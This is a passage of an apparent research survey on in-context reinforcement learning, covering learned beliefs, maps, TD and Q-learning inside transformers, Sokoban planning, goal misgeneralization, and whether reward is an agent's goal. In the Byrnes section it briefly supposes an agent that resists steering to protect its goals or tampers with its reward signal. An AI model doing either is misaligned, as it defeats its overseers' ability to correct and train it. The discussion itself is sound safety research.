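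RL² came close to the best possible score on most of the tasks. But when Kuo and colleagues repeated Mikulik and colleagues' translation test, they too had trouble predicting the network's recurrent state from the ideal beliefs.

They then trained a different kind of agent, in which one network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate network learned to choose actions from the first network's summary. This summary matched the ideal beliefs more closely than the RL² agent's did. Both agents had summary layers of the same size, so size alone does not explain the difference.

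The cleaner beliefs helped on harder tasks. In a version of the eleven-armed bandit from the 2016 DeepMind paper, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first, but only the predictive agent consistently used what it revealed. The predictive agent also did better when Kuo and colleagues made the clues in the moving-tiger task more accurate than they had been in training, averaging about −16, compared with −26 for RL².

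These results support the belief account as a description of what RL² does, but not as an exact description of what it stores. They also show that the part of an agent that learns within a task doesn't have to be trained to obtain reward, since in the predictive agent it was trained only to predict. Training that part on reward as well did not bring its beliefs closer to the ideal.

### A transformer that builds a map

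In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) reconstructed the procedures that three-layer decision-pretrained transformers use to navigate. Each memory token in a transformer's context recorded the state, action, next state and reward from one step of a mostly random walk. A final query token gave the agent's current state, and the network had to predict the best action there.

One set of tasks used a five-by-five grid with a reward on one square. The network received each square as a list of ten random numbers rather than as coordinates. These lists changed from task to task, but neighbouring squares had somewhat similar lists. The other set used tree-shaped mazes with seven levels and up to 127 positions. The agent could move up towards the root, down to the left, down to the right, or stay still, and the reward was at the end of a branch.

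In new grids, the transformer performed almost as well as possible once its context included a single reward. When the context showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer still took the shortest path in over 60% of tests, often through squares it had not seen. Random moves would have done so in about 2%.

#### What the network represents

As the context grew longer, the transformer's representations of the squares became arranged like the grid. This happened even when Fang and Rajan removed all the rewards, so the network was learning the layout separately from the location of the reward. It also came to represent the same square similarly in different tasks, even though the lists of numbers in those tasks were unrelated. In the tree mazes, the representations captured the main branches but less of the detail.

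The transformer built a map even though it was trained only to predict the best action. The map evidently helped it make that prediction.

#### How it chooses a move

Fang and Rajan suggest that in the grid the transformer works as follows:

1. It combines the recorded steps into a map.
2. It works out the direction from the current square to the reward.
3. It moves in that direction.

By the second layer, probes could decode both the agent's position and the direction to the reward. When Fang and Rajan blocked the query token in that layer from attending to memories of squares near the agent or the reward, the network's predictions got worse. Doing the same in the other two layers had little effect, so the direction calculation seems to take place in the second layer. Moving in a straight line works well in these grids because they have no inner walls, but it could fail in a grid that had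 them.

The tree maze requires a different method. In a full maze, the agent should go down to the left or right at only six positions, all on the path from the root to the reward. From anywhere else except the reward itself, it should go up. The transformer appears to do this:

1. Starting from the reward, it links recorded steps back towards the root and marks those that lie on the path.
2. It checks whether any marked step involves the agent's current position.
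3. If there is one, it takes the left or right move that the step indicates. If not, it goes up.

Suppose the random walk went from a left-hand branch up to the junction above it, and the reward is down that branch. The memory records an upward move, but the agent at the junction needs to go down to reach the reward. Probes showed that the memory token also encodes the reverse move, so the agent can use a memory of leaving the branch to go back into it.

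An intervention supported this account. When Fang and Rajan let the query token in the last layer attend only to memories involving the current position, the transformer's choice did not change. Keeping only the marked memories also left the choice unchanged, but keeping only the unmarked ones made it worse. By the last layer, the relevant memories already contained the information the network needed to choose.

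#### Results stored in memory

The memory tokens come before the query and cannot attend to it, so their contents must be computed without information about where the agent will be when it has to choose. Each token starts as a record of one step, and the layers then add results such as a position, a direction or a mark. Fang and Rajan call this caching, because the network stores intermediate results for later use.

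Fang and Rajan also tested whether the procedure matched either standard kind of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner would normally store the value of each state. In the grid, probes could read such values, but the probes were more accurate when value was defined by straight-line distance to the reward than by the number of moves. This suggests that the probes were picking up the map. In the tree maze, the probes could read values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which is not enough to guide the agent from farther away.

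When the transformer chose an action, it relied mainly on memories from near the two ends of the route between the agent and the reward. Blocking the query's attention to memories from the middle of the route did little harm. A model-based learner would plan a route through those middle positions. Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer's procedure is neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense.

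This is good evidence that the network does not plan a route when it chooses an action, but weaker evidence that it does not plan at all. In the tree maze, the network seems to link steps backwards from the reward in advance, which is a way of finding a route. The interventions that blocked the query's attention left this earlier computation in place.

### Temporal-difference learning in the forward pass

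For simpler networks, researchers can state the inner algorithm exactly. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) studies policy evaluation, in which the network estimates how much reward a fixed policy will earn from a given state, without choosing any actions.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard method for this. It describes each state by a list of features $\phi$ and estimates the state's value as $w^\top\phi$, where $w$ is a list of adjustable numbers. For a step from state $j$ to state $j+1$ with reward $R_{j+1}$, the TD error is

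$$
\delta_j=R_{j+1}+\gamma\,w^\top\phi_{j+1}-w^\top\phi_j
$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The error is positive if the reward and the next state together look better than the current estimate. With $n$ recorded steps, one update of the batch version is

$$
w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\delta_j\,\phi_j
$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the errors are calculated with $w_l$.

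Wang, Blaser and colleagues constructed their network as a linear transformer. In an ordinary transformer, a function called softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A linear transformer uses the scores directly, which makes it easier to analyse. Its input has one column for each recorded step, containing the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. A final column contains the features of the state whose value the network must estimate.

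In the construction, each layer performs one TD update. The reward entries serve as the first errors because every value estimate starts at zero. At each layer, attention compares the features in different columns and uses the current errors to correct every error entry and the estimate in the final column. The list $w$ never appears in the network, although its effects do.

For example, suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the step size is large enough to remove an error in one update, the network proceeds as follows.

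| | Error at A | Error at B | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first layer assigns a high value to B, and the second uses that value to update the value of A. A network with more layers can therefore carry out more updates.

Training also produced this algorithm. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, with every weight free to change and accurate value estimates as the only objective. Averaged over 30 runs, the weights closely matched the construction after rescaling. TD did not emerge when the tasks always had the same transition probabilities or the same features, presumably because the network could then store more of the answer in its weights.

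This is strong evidence that outer training can produce a recognizable learning algorithm that nobody programmed in. The explanation of why this happens is less complete. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved, for one layer, that once training reaches a certain set of weights it stays there, but they did not prove that training will reach that set.

#### Softmax and chain of thought

*Beyond Linear Attention* extends the construction to softmax attention. In this version, an error at one state affects the estimates for other states in proportion to their similarity to that state. The paper also proves that the constructed weights minimize a training loss and reports that they emerged in experiments.

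*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stack of layers with one layer applied repeatedly. Chain of thought usually means reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In this network, each "thought" is a new version of the list $w$, which the network adds to its context and reads at the next step. With the constructed weights, each step is exactly one batch TD update.

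Xie and colleagues proved that with a suitable step size and enough data, the error after $k$ steps satisfies, with high probability,

$$
\mathcal L(w_k)\le C\left[\left(1-\frac{\alpha\mu}{2}\right)^k\mathcal L(w_0)+\varepsilon^2\right]
$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures how far $w$ is from the solution TD would reach with unlimited data, and $C$ and $\mu$ are constants for the task. The first term shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. The second, $\varepsilon^2$, depends on the amount of data in the context and falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Longer reasoning therefore helps only until the network has extracted what its data can tell it.

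They also proved that, as the number of steps grows, no other weights achieve a lower training loss than the constructed ones. Other weights might do equally well, and the proof does not show that training will find the constructed weights. But in an experiment with 5,000 tasks and 16 reasoning steps, the trained weights had a pattern close to the constructed one.

#### From estimating values to comparing actions

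Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, did the same for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and can therefore improve a policy. After each recorded step, Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. The two-layer transformer approximates this with the weights

$$
\pi_a=\frac{\exp(q_a/\tau)}{\sum_b\exp(q_b/\tau)}
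$$

where $q_a$ is the estimated value of next action $a$. As the temperature $\tau$ falls towards zero, all the weight moves to the best action. The first layer makes this comparison, and the second updates the value estimates.

The trained weights recovered this structure, including the comparison of actions. But the network had learned by copying the updates of a Q-learning algorithm. Mo and colleagues had also given it the features of every possible next action and fixed which parts of the input could attend to which. The experiment shows that training on Q-learning's updates can produce the algorithm's internal steps, but not that training on reward would lead a network to Q-learning.

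Researchers have constructed weights for every algorithm in the table below, but have found only some of them in trained networks.

| Algorithm | Network | Found after training? |
|---|---|---|
| TD | Linear transformer | Yes, after training to estimate values |
| Residual gradient, TD(λ) and average-reward TD | Linear transformer | No |
| TD weighted by similarity | Softmax transformer | Yes, in small experiments |
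| One TD update per generated step | One-layer linear transformer | Yes, in small experiments |
| Q-learning with a temperature | Two-layer transformer | Yes, after training to copy Q-learning's updates |

### "Mesa-optimization" without a goal in the world

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues used the word "mesa-optimization" for a related result in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers to predict sequences in which a hidden matrix, different for each sequence, determined how one item led to the next. A network can estimate this matrix, $W$, by reducing the regression loss

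$$
L(W)=\frac12\sum_i\left\|s_{i+1}-Ws_i\right\|^2
$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th item. Starting from $W=0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ predicts that the item after $s_t$ will be

$$
\eta\sum_i s_{i+1}\left(s_i^\top s_t\right)
$$

Linear attention can compare the current item with each earlier one, weight what came after each earlier item by that similarity, and add up the results. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that their trained networks first paired each item with the next and then reduced a loss for predicting the next item.

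A network that runs gradient descent arguably contains a mesa-optimizer, even by Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition. Its mesa-objective, however, is to fit the sequence in its context. The loss measures prediction error and does not rank possible futures, and the network does not act on whatever produces the sequence.

### Prediction errors in a language model

Large language models have too many weights for anyone to compare them all with a construction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) instead looked for signals resembling TD errors in Llama 3 70B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once.

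Llama played a simplified two-step task 30 times in each run, with random choices in the first seven. A Q-learning model fitted its choices better than a model that considered only immediate reward. In the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, one feature correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learning model's TD error. When Demircan and colleagues switched this feature off, Llama earned less and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off the block's least correlated feature did not make Llama behave less like a Q-learner.

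The intervention shows that Llama was using the feature, but it does not establish that Llama was running TD learning. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the TD error share only about a third of their variance, and the feature was the best match from a large search. The feature might represent surprise more generally. In a second task, where Llama had to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid, some features matched more closely, with correlations of at least 0.75. Switching off four of these features made Llama's predictions worse.

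Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals when Llama predicted a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards. TD learning can predict future states as well as rewards, so such a signal does not imply that a model is trying to obtain reward.

### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of inner search comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained on the game by a model-free algorithm. The network was given no model of the game and no planning procedure, but it could perform three rounds of computation before each move.

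Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. They first trained probes to predict, for each square of the eight-by-eight board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the board. The probes were also very simple, so they are unlikely to have worked out the plans themselves.

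Together, the probe readings formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes change as the network computed. In one example, the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended routes forwards from a box, backwards from a target, or in several places at once. This resembled bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends.

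Altering the agent's representations steered it into forming and carrying out different plans. This makes it unlikely that the probes were only detecting a prediction of what the agent was going to do anyway, which the probe results alone could not rule out. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute.

However, this agent is not an in-context reinforcement learner, because it can see the whole Sokoban board and does not have to discover a hidden task from rewards. It is evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner, but not that learning within a task requires one.

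### Which kinds of optimizer these are

By Demski's broader definition, which includes control, every successful in-context reinforcement learner is an optimizer, and we can tell this from behaviour alone.

Some of the small transformers also meet a more specific definition because they repeatedly reduce an error as they process their context. The regression networks do this by gradient descent. TD learning differs slightly because its target depends on its own changing estimates, so it does not descend a fixed loss. Both methods improve an estimate or a prediction.

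The Sokoban agent comes closest to searching for plans that serve an objective, although the probes found its plans but not a separate representation of the objective it uses to judge them. Among the in-context learners, the Q-learning transformer compares possible next actions by expected reward, but it learned to do this from an algorithm that already did. Fang and Rajan's transformer seems to find routes in advance in the tree maze, but it follows a simple direction rule in the grid.

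No study described above has found an in-context reinforcement learner that learned to search over plans from training on reward alone. Most of the networks researchers have examined closely are small, and their tasks can be solved without such a search. AdA's tasks are much harder, but nobody has reconstructed the algorithm it runs in comparable detail.

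## Is reward the agent's goal or only its evidence?

An agent that finds the better arm of a bandit uses reward to decide which arm to pull. It may be trying to get reward or something else that reward is evidence of, or training may have left it with a habit of repeating rewarded actions. Knowing the agent's algorithm would help distinguish these possibilities, but for most agents nobody knows it. Another approach is to predict how each kind of agent would behave if the reward changed.

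### Three policies with the same score

A reward maximizer chooses the action that it expects to bring the most observed reward:

$$
\pi_R(h_t)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k\;\middle|\;h_t,\,a_t=a\right]
$$

An agent with a goal of its own has a fixed function $U$ that gives a value to each state of the world, and chooses

$$
\pi_U(h_t)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} U(s_k)\;\middle|\;h_t,\,a_t=a\right]
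$$

Here $s_k$ is the state that follows the action at step $k$, and both formulas assume that the agent keeps choosing actions in the same way. In the second formula, rewards appear only as part of the history $h_t$, where they help the agent work out what it can't see. For example, an agent that wants to be in the room with the treasure might learn from a reward that it has arrived.

A learned mapping, $\pi_f(h_t)=f_\theta(h_t)$, takes a history and outputs an action without representing any objective. The two maximizers also map histories to actions, so the learned mapping differs from them in how the network computes the action.

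Now suppose that $r_k=U(s_k)$ in every training task. The two expectations are then equal for every history that training can produce, so both maximizers choose the same actions, apart from ties. A mapping that has learned those actions chooses them too, and therefore

$$
J(\pi_R)=J(\pi_U)=J(\pi_f)
$$

The training score can't distinguish between the three, but gradient descent may still find one more easily than the others. Much of the disagreement about reward is over which one.

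### A maze with a red object

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent is trained in mazes with four alcoves, which hold a red, a blue, a green and a yellow object. The objects change places between episodes but stay put for all ten trials of an episode. During training, touching the red object gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial, and nothing else earns a reward. After freezing the weights, the experimenter tries three changes: moving the reward to the blue object, removing it, and adding a lever that gives a reward of 1 for every pull. In the lever test, the red object still gives its reward, and the agent pulls the lever once by accident.

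| Agent | Reward at blue | No reward | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer that thinks anything might pay | Tries red, then searches until it finds blue | Tries red, then searches elsewhere | Keeps pulling |
| Agent whose goal is to touch red | Keeps going to red | Keeps going to red | Ignores it |
| Mapping: return to the last rewarded place, otherwise wander | Wanders until it finds blue, then returns there | Wanders | Goes back to it |
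| Mapping: approach red things | Keeps going to red | Keeps going to red | Ignores it |

The tests separate agents that follow reward from agents that stick to red, but in each case a mapping with no objective behaves much like one of the maximizers. Harder tests would narrow the possibilities. If the experimenter closed the usual corridor, an agent that only repeated its earlier movements would fail, while one that planned a route could find another way. But a network with more learned responses might also pass that test. To rule this out, researchers would have to examine the network's computation, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

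An agent whose goal is to reach a red object can also look like a reward maximizer. If the lighting is poor and the agent relies on reward to identify the red object, it will mistake a rewarded blue object for the red one and keep returning to it. The experimenter therefore has to make sure that the agent can tell the colours apart without using reward.

### When a reward maximizer stops following reward

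The reward maximizer in the table thinks that anything might pay, but nothing in its training would have taught it this. An ideal meta-trained agent updates its beliefs about which task it faces by Bayes' rule:

$$
P(M\mid h_t)=\frac{p(M)\,P(h_t\mid M)}{\sum_{M'}p(M')\,P(h_t\mid M')}
$$

where $p(M)$ is the share of training tasks that are of type $M$, and $P(h_t\mid M)$ is the probability of seeing the history's observations and rewards in that task, given the agent's actions. If no training maze paid at the blue object, $p(M)$ is zero for such mazes, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

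When this agent touches the red object and gets no reward, the history is impossible in every task it was trained on. The denominator is zero too, so the formula is undefined. The training objective doesn't determine what the network does either, because training never scores the network on such a history. Its behavior then depends on how it happens to generalize.

Suppose instead that one training maze in 1,000 paid at the blue object, and that one time in ten the reward failed to appear when it should have. After $n$ visits to the red object without reward, the odds that blue is the one that pays are

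$$
\frac{1}{999}\times 10^{\,n}
$$

to 1. That is about 1 to 100 after one failure, even after three and 10 to 1 after four. This agent would follow the reward to the blue object. If nothing paid at all, it would end up alternating between red and blue, and would never try the green object.

An agent that keeps going to red may therefore have reward as its only goal and be certain that the reward is at red. Likewise, the failure to make the simulated ant walk backwards is not evidence that walking forwards was itself one of the agent's goals.

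If the rewarded colour varies from maze to maze during training, an agent that only seeks red will score badly, and outer training will select against it. The same applies to bandit training, because nothing about an arm reveals in advance whether it is the better one. We should therefore expect agents trained on bandits to follow reward, regardless of how they work internally.

### What happens when experimenters alter the signal

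In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues tested a variant of their agent that used separate recurrent networks to choose actions and to estimate future reward. The network that chose actions received the reward prediction error instead of the reward itself. It performed about as well as the original design on the paper's other tasks.

The test was based on an experiment with rats. A safe arm always paid 1, and a risky arm paid 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, so it was worth 0.5 per pull in some episodes and 2 in others. The agent had to pull each arm five times and then had 20 free choices. With the weights frozen, Wang and colleagues altered the prediction error in three ways:

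- They subtracted 4 whenever the risky arm paid, which imitates blocking dopamine.
- They subtracted 1 whenever the agent chose the safe arm.
- They added 1 whenever the risky arm failed to pay, which imitates triggering dopamine.

The network's choices shifted much as the rats' had. Blocking the signal for an arm made the network choose that arm less often, and adding to the signal after a failure made it choose the arm more often. Because the weights could not change, the signal must have acted through the network's activations.

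All three kinds of agent would do this. A reward maximizer would respond as if it had received less reward, an agent with a goal of its own would treat the signal as evidence about that goal, and a mapping would respond as training had shaped it to. The network had no other information about the reward from each arm, so it could not have detected the tampering. The result confirms that the signal guides the choices, as the 2016 experiment had already suggested by removing reward from the inputs.

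The experiment exposes an ambiguity in the phrase "maximizing reward", because the arms gave the same rewards as before and only the reports of those rewards changed. If the network avoided the risky arm when that arm was worth more, it lost actual reward by relying on the reports. Wang and colleagues point out that the input doesn't even have to be reward. An agent that learned from a correlated signal, such as taste, could adapt without ever observing the reward that trained it.

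AdA is harder to classify because it receives an encoding of its goal as well as its previous reward. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, an agent gets reward if and only if its goal is satisfied, so the reward always matches the encoded goal. The comparisons of memory, curriculum, size and distillation described earlier kept both inputs. A direct test would encode one goal and reward the agent for another. The closest evidence is the task in which AdA kept going towards the wrong cube, but neither input was controlling its behaviour there.

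The networks trained by imitation also follow reward, although neither algorithm distillation nor decision pretraining trains them to maximize it over the whole episode.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reinforcement learning don't necessarily want reward, though many people expect them to because the training algorithm maximizes it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. The definition concerns behaviour, so even a learned mapping could meet it, and the lever in the maze tests whether an agent does.

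In Turner's argument, reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize rubbish and pick it up. The AI may later discover that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek the button.

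Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't settle whether reward is their goal. In an example much like the maze, the target is the only red object, so selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. As described above, both aims earn the same score. Turner also uses the comparison with evolution mentioned earlier.

Theorems also show that certain algorithms will converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that they don't help here because they require an agent to explore far more than any real one could, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

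In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the post's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. RL² and the DeepMind group's networks were trained this way, while AdA's algorithm also learns to predict rewards. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2024, Gwern Branwen argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

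#### When reward is also an input

Turner's post treats reward as something that changes the weights. It doesn't discuss agents that also observe their rewards, and part of its argument is weaker for them. Turner asks why an agent early in training would start thinking about reward, any more than about the colour of the walls in the room where it gets rewarded. An in-context learner has a good reason to think about reward, because in a bandit only the record of rewards shows which arm is better. Computations that read this record and act on it therefore lead to more reward, and by Turner's own account, training should strengthen them.

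Turner discusses a similar point about agents that train on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Every task could strengthen reward-related thinking, while the skills specific to a task help only with that task. Meta-training is such a curriculum. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, whatever their motive.

The argument from inputs is enough to explain reward-following, but it doesn't show that the agent values reward. We can ask Turner's question in the maze but not in a bandit, where there is no task apart from getting reward and an arm that gives reward is already a lever. However, the maze agent could do well in training by looking for red and ignoring reward.

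Turner also expects an intelligent agent that cares about tidying to avoid the reward button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead. Once the weights are frozen, pressing the button can change only the agent's memory, so an agent that understood this would have less reason to avoid it.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the post on the forum, agreed that it isn't true by definition that trained agents will care about reward, and complained that "maximizing reward" can mean several things. Järviniemi later clarified that some forms of reward-seeking still seemed very likely. I think this is compatible with Turner's main point that concluding agents will care about reward requires an argument about what training does.

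### Steered optimizers

In-context learners also resemble a design described in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Steven Byrnes, 2020). Byrnes thought this design was at least as likely as mesa-optimizers in future AI. In it, programmers write the inner learner themselves, and it builds a model of the world, makes plans and keeps learning without ever being reset. A second system watches it and sends it rewards as it runs. The inner learner works out what tends to go with reward, adopts that as a goal and plans how to get it.

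Byrnes explains that programmers can't simply write the goal into the code, because the system has to form its own concepts first. A newly started system has no concept of a paperclip, so nobody can tell it to make paperclips. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with evolutionarily older regions steering the neocortex. For example, if you try a new food and love it, you gain a new goal, which may lead you to plan a trip to a different shop.

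An in-context learner shares features with both of Byrnes's scenarios. Outer training produces the inner learner, as it would a mesa-optimizer, but reward then guides that learner while it runs. Byrnes notes that the two scenarios can occur together, as they do in the brain if evolution produced the steering. An in-context learner differs mainly in duration, because it starts afresh with each episode.

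This suggests a possibility that the three policies leave out, because $U$ was fixed in the weights. An agent might acquire a goal from reward during an episode and then keep it. In the maze, it could learn in the first few trials that blue is rewarded, come to want blue, and keep seeking it after the reward has moved to green. A reward maximizer with suitable beliefs would switch to green. To distinguish the two agents, an experimenter would have to move the reward within an episode, and include such moves in training so that a reward maximizer would learn that they can happen.

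A steered agent could also resist being steered. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction, which protects their current goals from a reward that would change them. An agent could instead want whatever the steering system rewards. Byrnes likens this to hedonism and doubts that it would be safe, because the agent would have a motive to tamper with the reward signal, and in the maze it would pull the lever.

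*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post from December 2025, makes a related distinction between the states an agent aims for and the measure of success that shapes those aims. After training stops, an agent only chooses actions, whereas people keep acquiring new aims as they act. In-context learners blur this division because feedback still changes what they do after their weights are fixed.

### Agents that never see their reward

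The best-known experiments on learned goals used a different kind of agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels, and tested them on slightly modified versions. In one game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

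This is goal misgeneralization. In the definition that *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates, a policy that earned high reward in training earns low reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if pursuing a different goal. The definition concerns behaviour, so it covers both an agent that wants to reach the end of the level and one that has merely learned to run right.

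In the usual Procgen set-up, the agent receives images of the screen as input. Reward changes its weights during training but is not an input, so once the weights are frozen, the agent cannot learn that the coin now matters more than the end of the level. An in-context learner receives reward as an input, so it could learn this. If it kept running past the coin over many trials despite earning nothing, that would be better evidence that it had a goal other than reward, provided its training had included tasks in which the source of reward changed. Without such tasks, a reward maximizer might fail in the same way.

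*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from ordinary incompetence in a new environment, and explains why the difference matters for an agent that plans. Such an agent needs a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. If its model of what is rewarding is wrong, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The same could happen within an episode. An in-context learner whose goal was to find red objects would find them more efficiently as it learned the maze, and its improvement would look like successful adaptation until someone checked the reward.

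Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can reduce the problem by helping the agent to tell the reward apart from things that merely accompany it. How much variety is enough depends partly on the training objective, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). The paper compares maximizing average reward with minimizing the worst regret:

$$
\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[V_M(\pi)\right]
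\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\min_\pi\;\max_M\left[V_M^\star-V_M(\pi)\right]
$$

where $V_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in task $M$ and $V_M^\star$ is the best possible.

Suppose each of the mazes has a single trial, and one maze in 1,000 gives its reward at the blue object instead of the red one. A policy that always goes to red gets an average reward of 0.999, so training that gets within 0.1% of the best average may never correct it. But its regret in the blue maze is 1, the maximum possible. The paper proves that approximately maximizing average reward allows goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimizing the worst regret does not. In its grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly varied levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the worst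 regret.

The meta-training objective $J(\theta)$ has this weakness because it is an average. AdA's curriculum offers some protection by favouring tasks with high estimated regret. But a curriculum can only choose among the tasks it is given, and no selection of XLand tasks could teach AdA whether to follow the goal encoding or the reward if they disagreed. Researchers have created such conflicts for language models by flipping the rewards in their context.

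## Do language models learn from reward in their context?

Language models are convenient for testing the role of reward because their context is text that researchers can edit. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, gives the model a task, and has a program or another model score its answer. The next prompt repeats the task and lists the earlier answers with their scores, and the model tries again. Each answer counts as one trial.

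The outer training of AdA and the RL² agents consisted of episodes of this kind. An ordinary language model's ability to learn from context comes only from text prediction and later fine-tuning. If the model's answers improve, it may be using the scores, or the earlier answers may be helping regardless of their scores.

### Early models explored badly

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main version, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 played 20 bandits of 500 pulls each. In more than 60% of them, it stopped choosing the best arm after some early pulls. With other prompts, models spread their pulls almost evenly and never settled on an arm.

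The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pulled each arm and the average reward from each. That summary is a sufficient statistic for the bandit, so the experimenters' program summarized the history for the model, whereas an RL² network does this in its hidden state. GPT-4 failed to explore well when the same prompt listed the raw history instead of the summary.

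These models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### The case that reward in context is enough

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tests models on classification tasks. In one, a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories without seeing a list of the categories. After each guess, the model receives feedback on whether the guess was right, but is not shown the correct category if it was wrong.

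Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B learned little when their context contained every past attempt, but they learned well when a program deleted the failures. In the most stable version, for each new question, the program also kept each past success with a probability of only 10%, which made the model's guesses more varied. Qwen's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, compared with 86.2% when it received correct examples from the start.

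The program uses the reward to delete the failures, so the model sees only correct answers and can learn from them as it would from any worked examples. Monea and colleagues point out that the model still has to find those answers by guessing. That is a fair reason to call the whole system a reinforcement learner, but it doesn't show that the model itself learns from reward.

Their tests with other kinds of memory are more informative. The table gives Llama's final accuracy, in percent, on the bank questions and on a second task with 150 categories. Each context contained a random tenth of the stored attempts.

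| Attempts in memory | Bank questions | 150 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Successes only | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| All, with true feedback | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| All, without feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All, with reversed feedback | 28.2 | 44.8 |

In these runs, the model without feedback gained nearly half as much as the model with true feedback, although Monea and colleagues describe the gains without true feedback as negligible. Feedback clearly helped, but seeing earlier questions and guesses also helped.

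Replacing the category names with meaningless labels made feedback matter more, because the models could no longer use their knowledge of English to match questions to categories. With these labels, the models learned nothing without feedback. When successes were kept in its context, Llama went from 0.8% to 27.6% on the task with 150 categories.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that reinforcement learning emerges in language models as they run. The prompt contains as many of the model's earlier answers as fit, including failures, each with a number labelled "Reward". In one version, the instructions alternate between trying something completely different and giving the best answer possible based on past attempts.

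They tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 also supplied the rewards, by judging whether 24 could still be reached after each step. With these rewards, it solved 90% of the problems at least once over 50 trials, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and 47% when it revised its answers using its own written criticism. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score per task averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 when it used written self-criticism.

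Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. But a reward of zero marks every attempt as a failure, so this isn't the same as removing the rewards. In another test they did remove the rewards, but they also asked the model only for new answers, so the effect of removing the rewards can't be isolated. They didn't test flipped or random rewards on any of these tasks.

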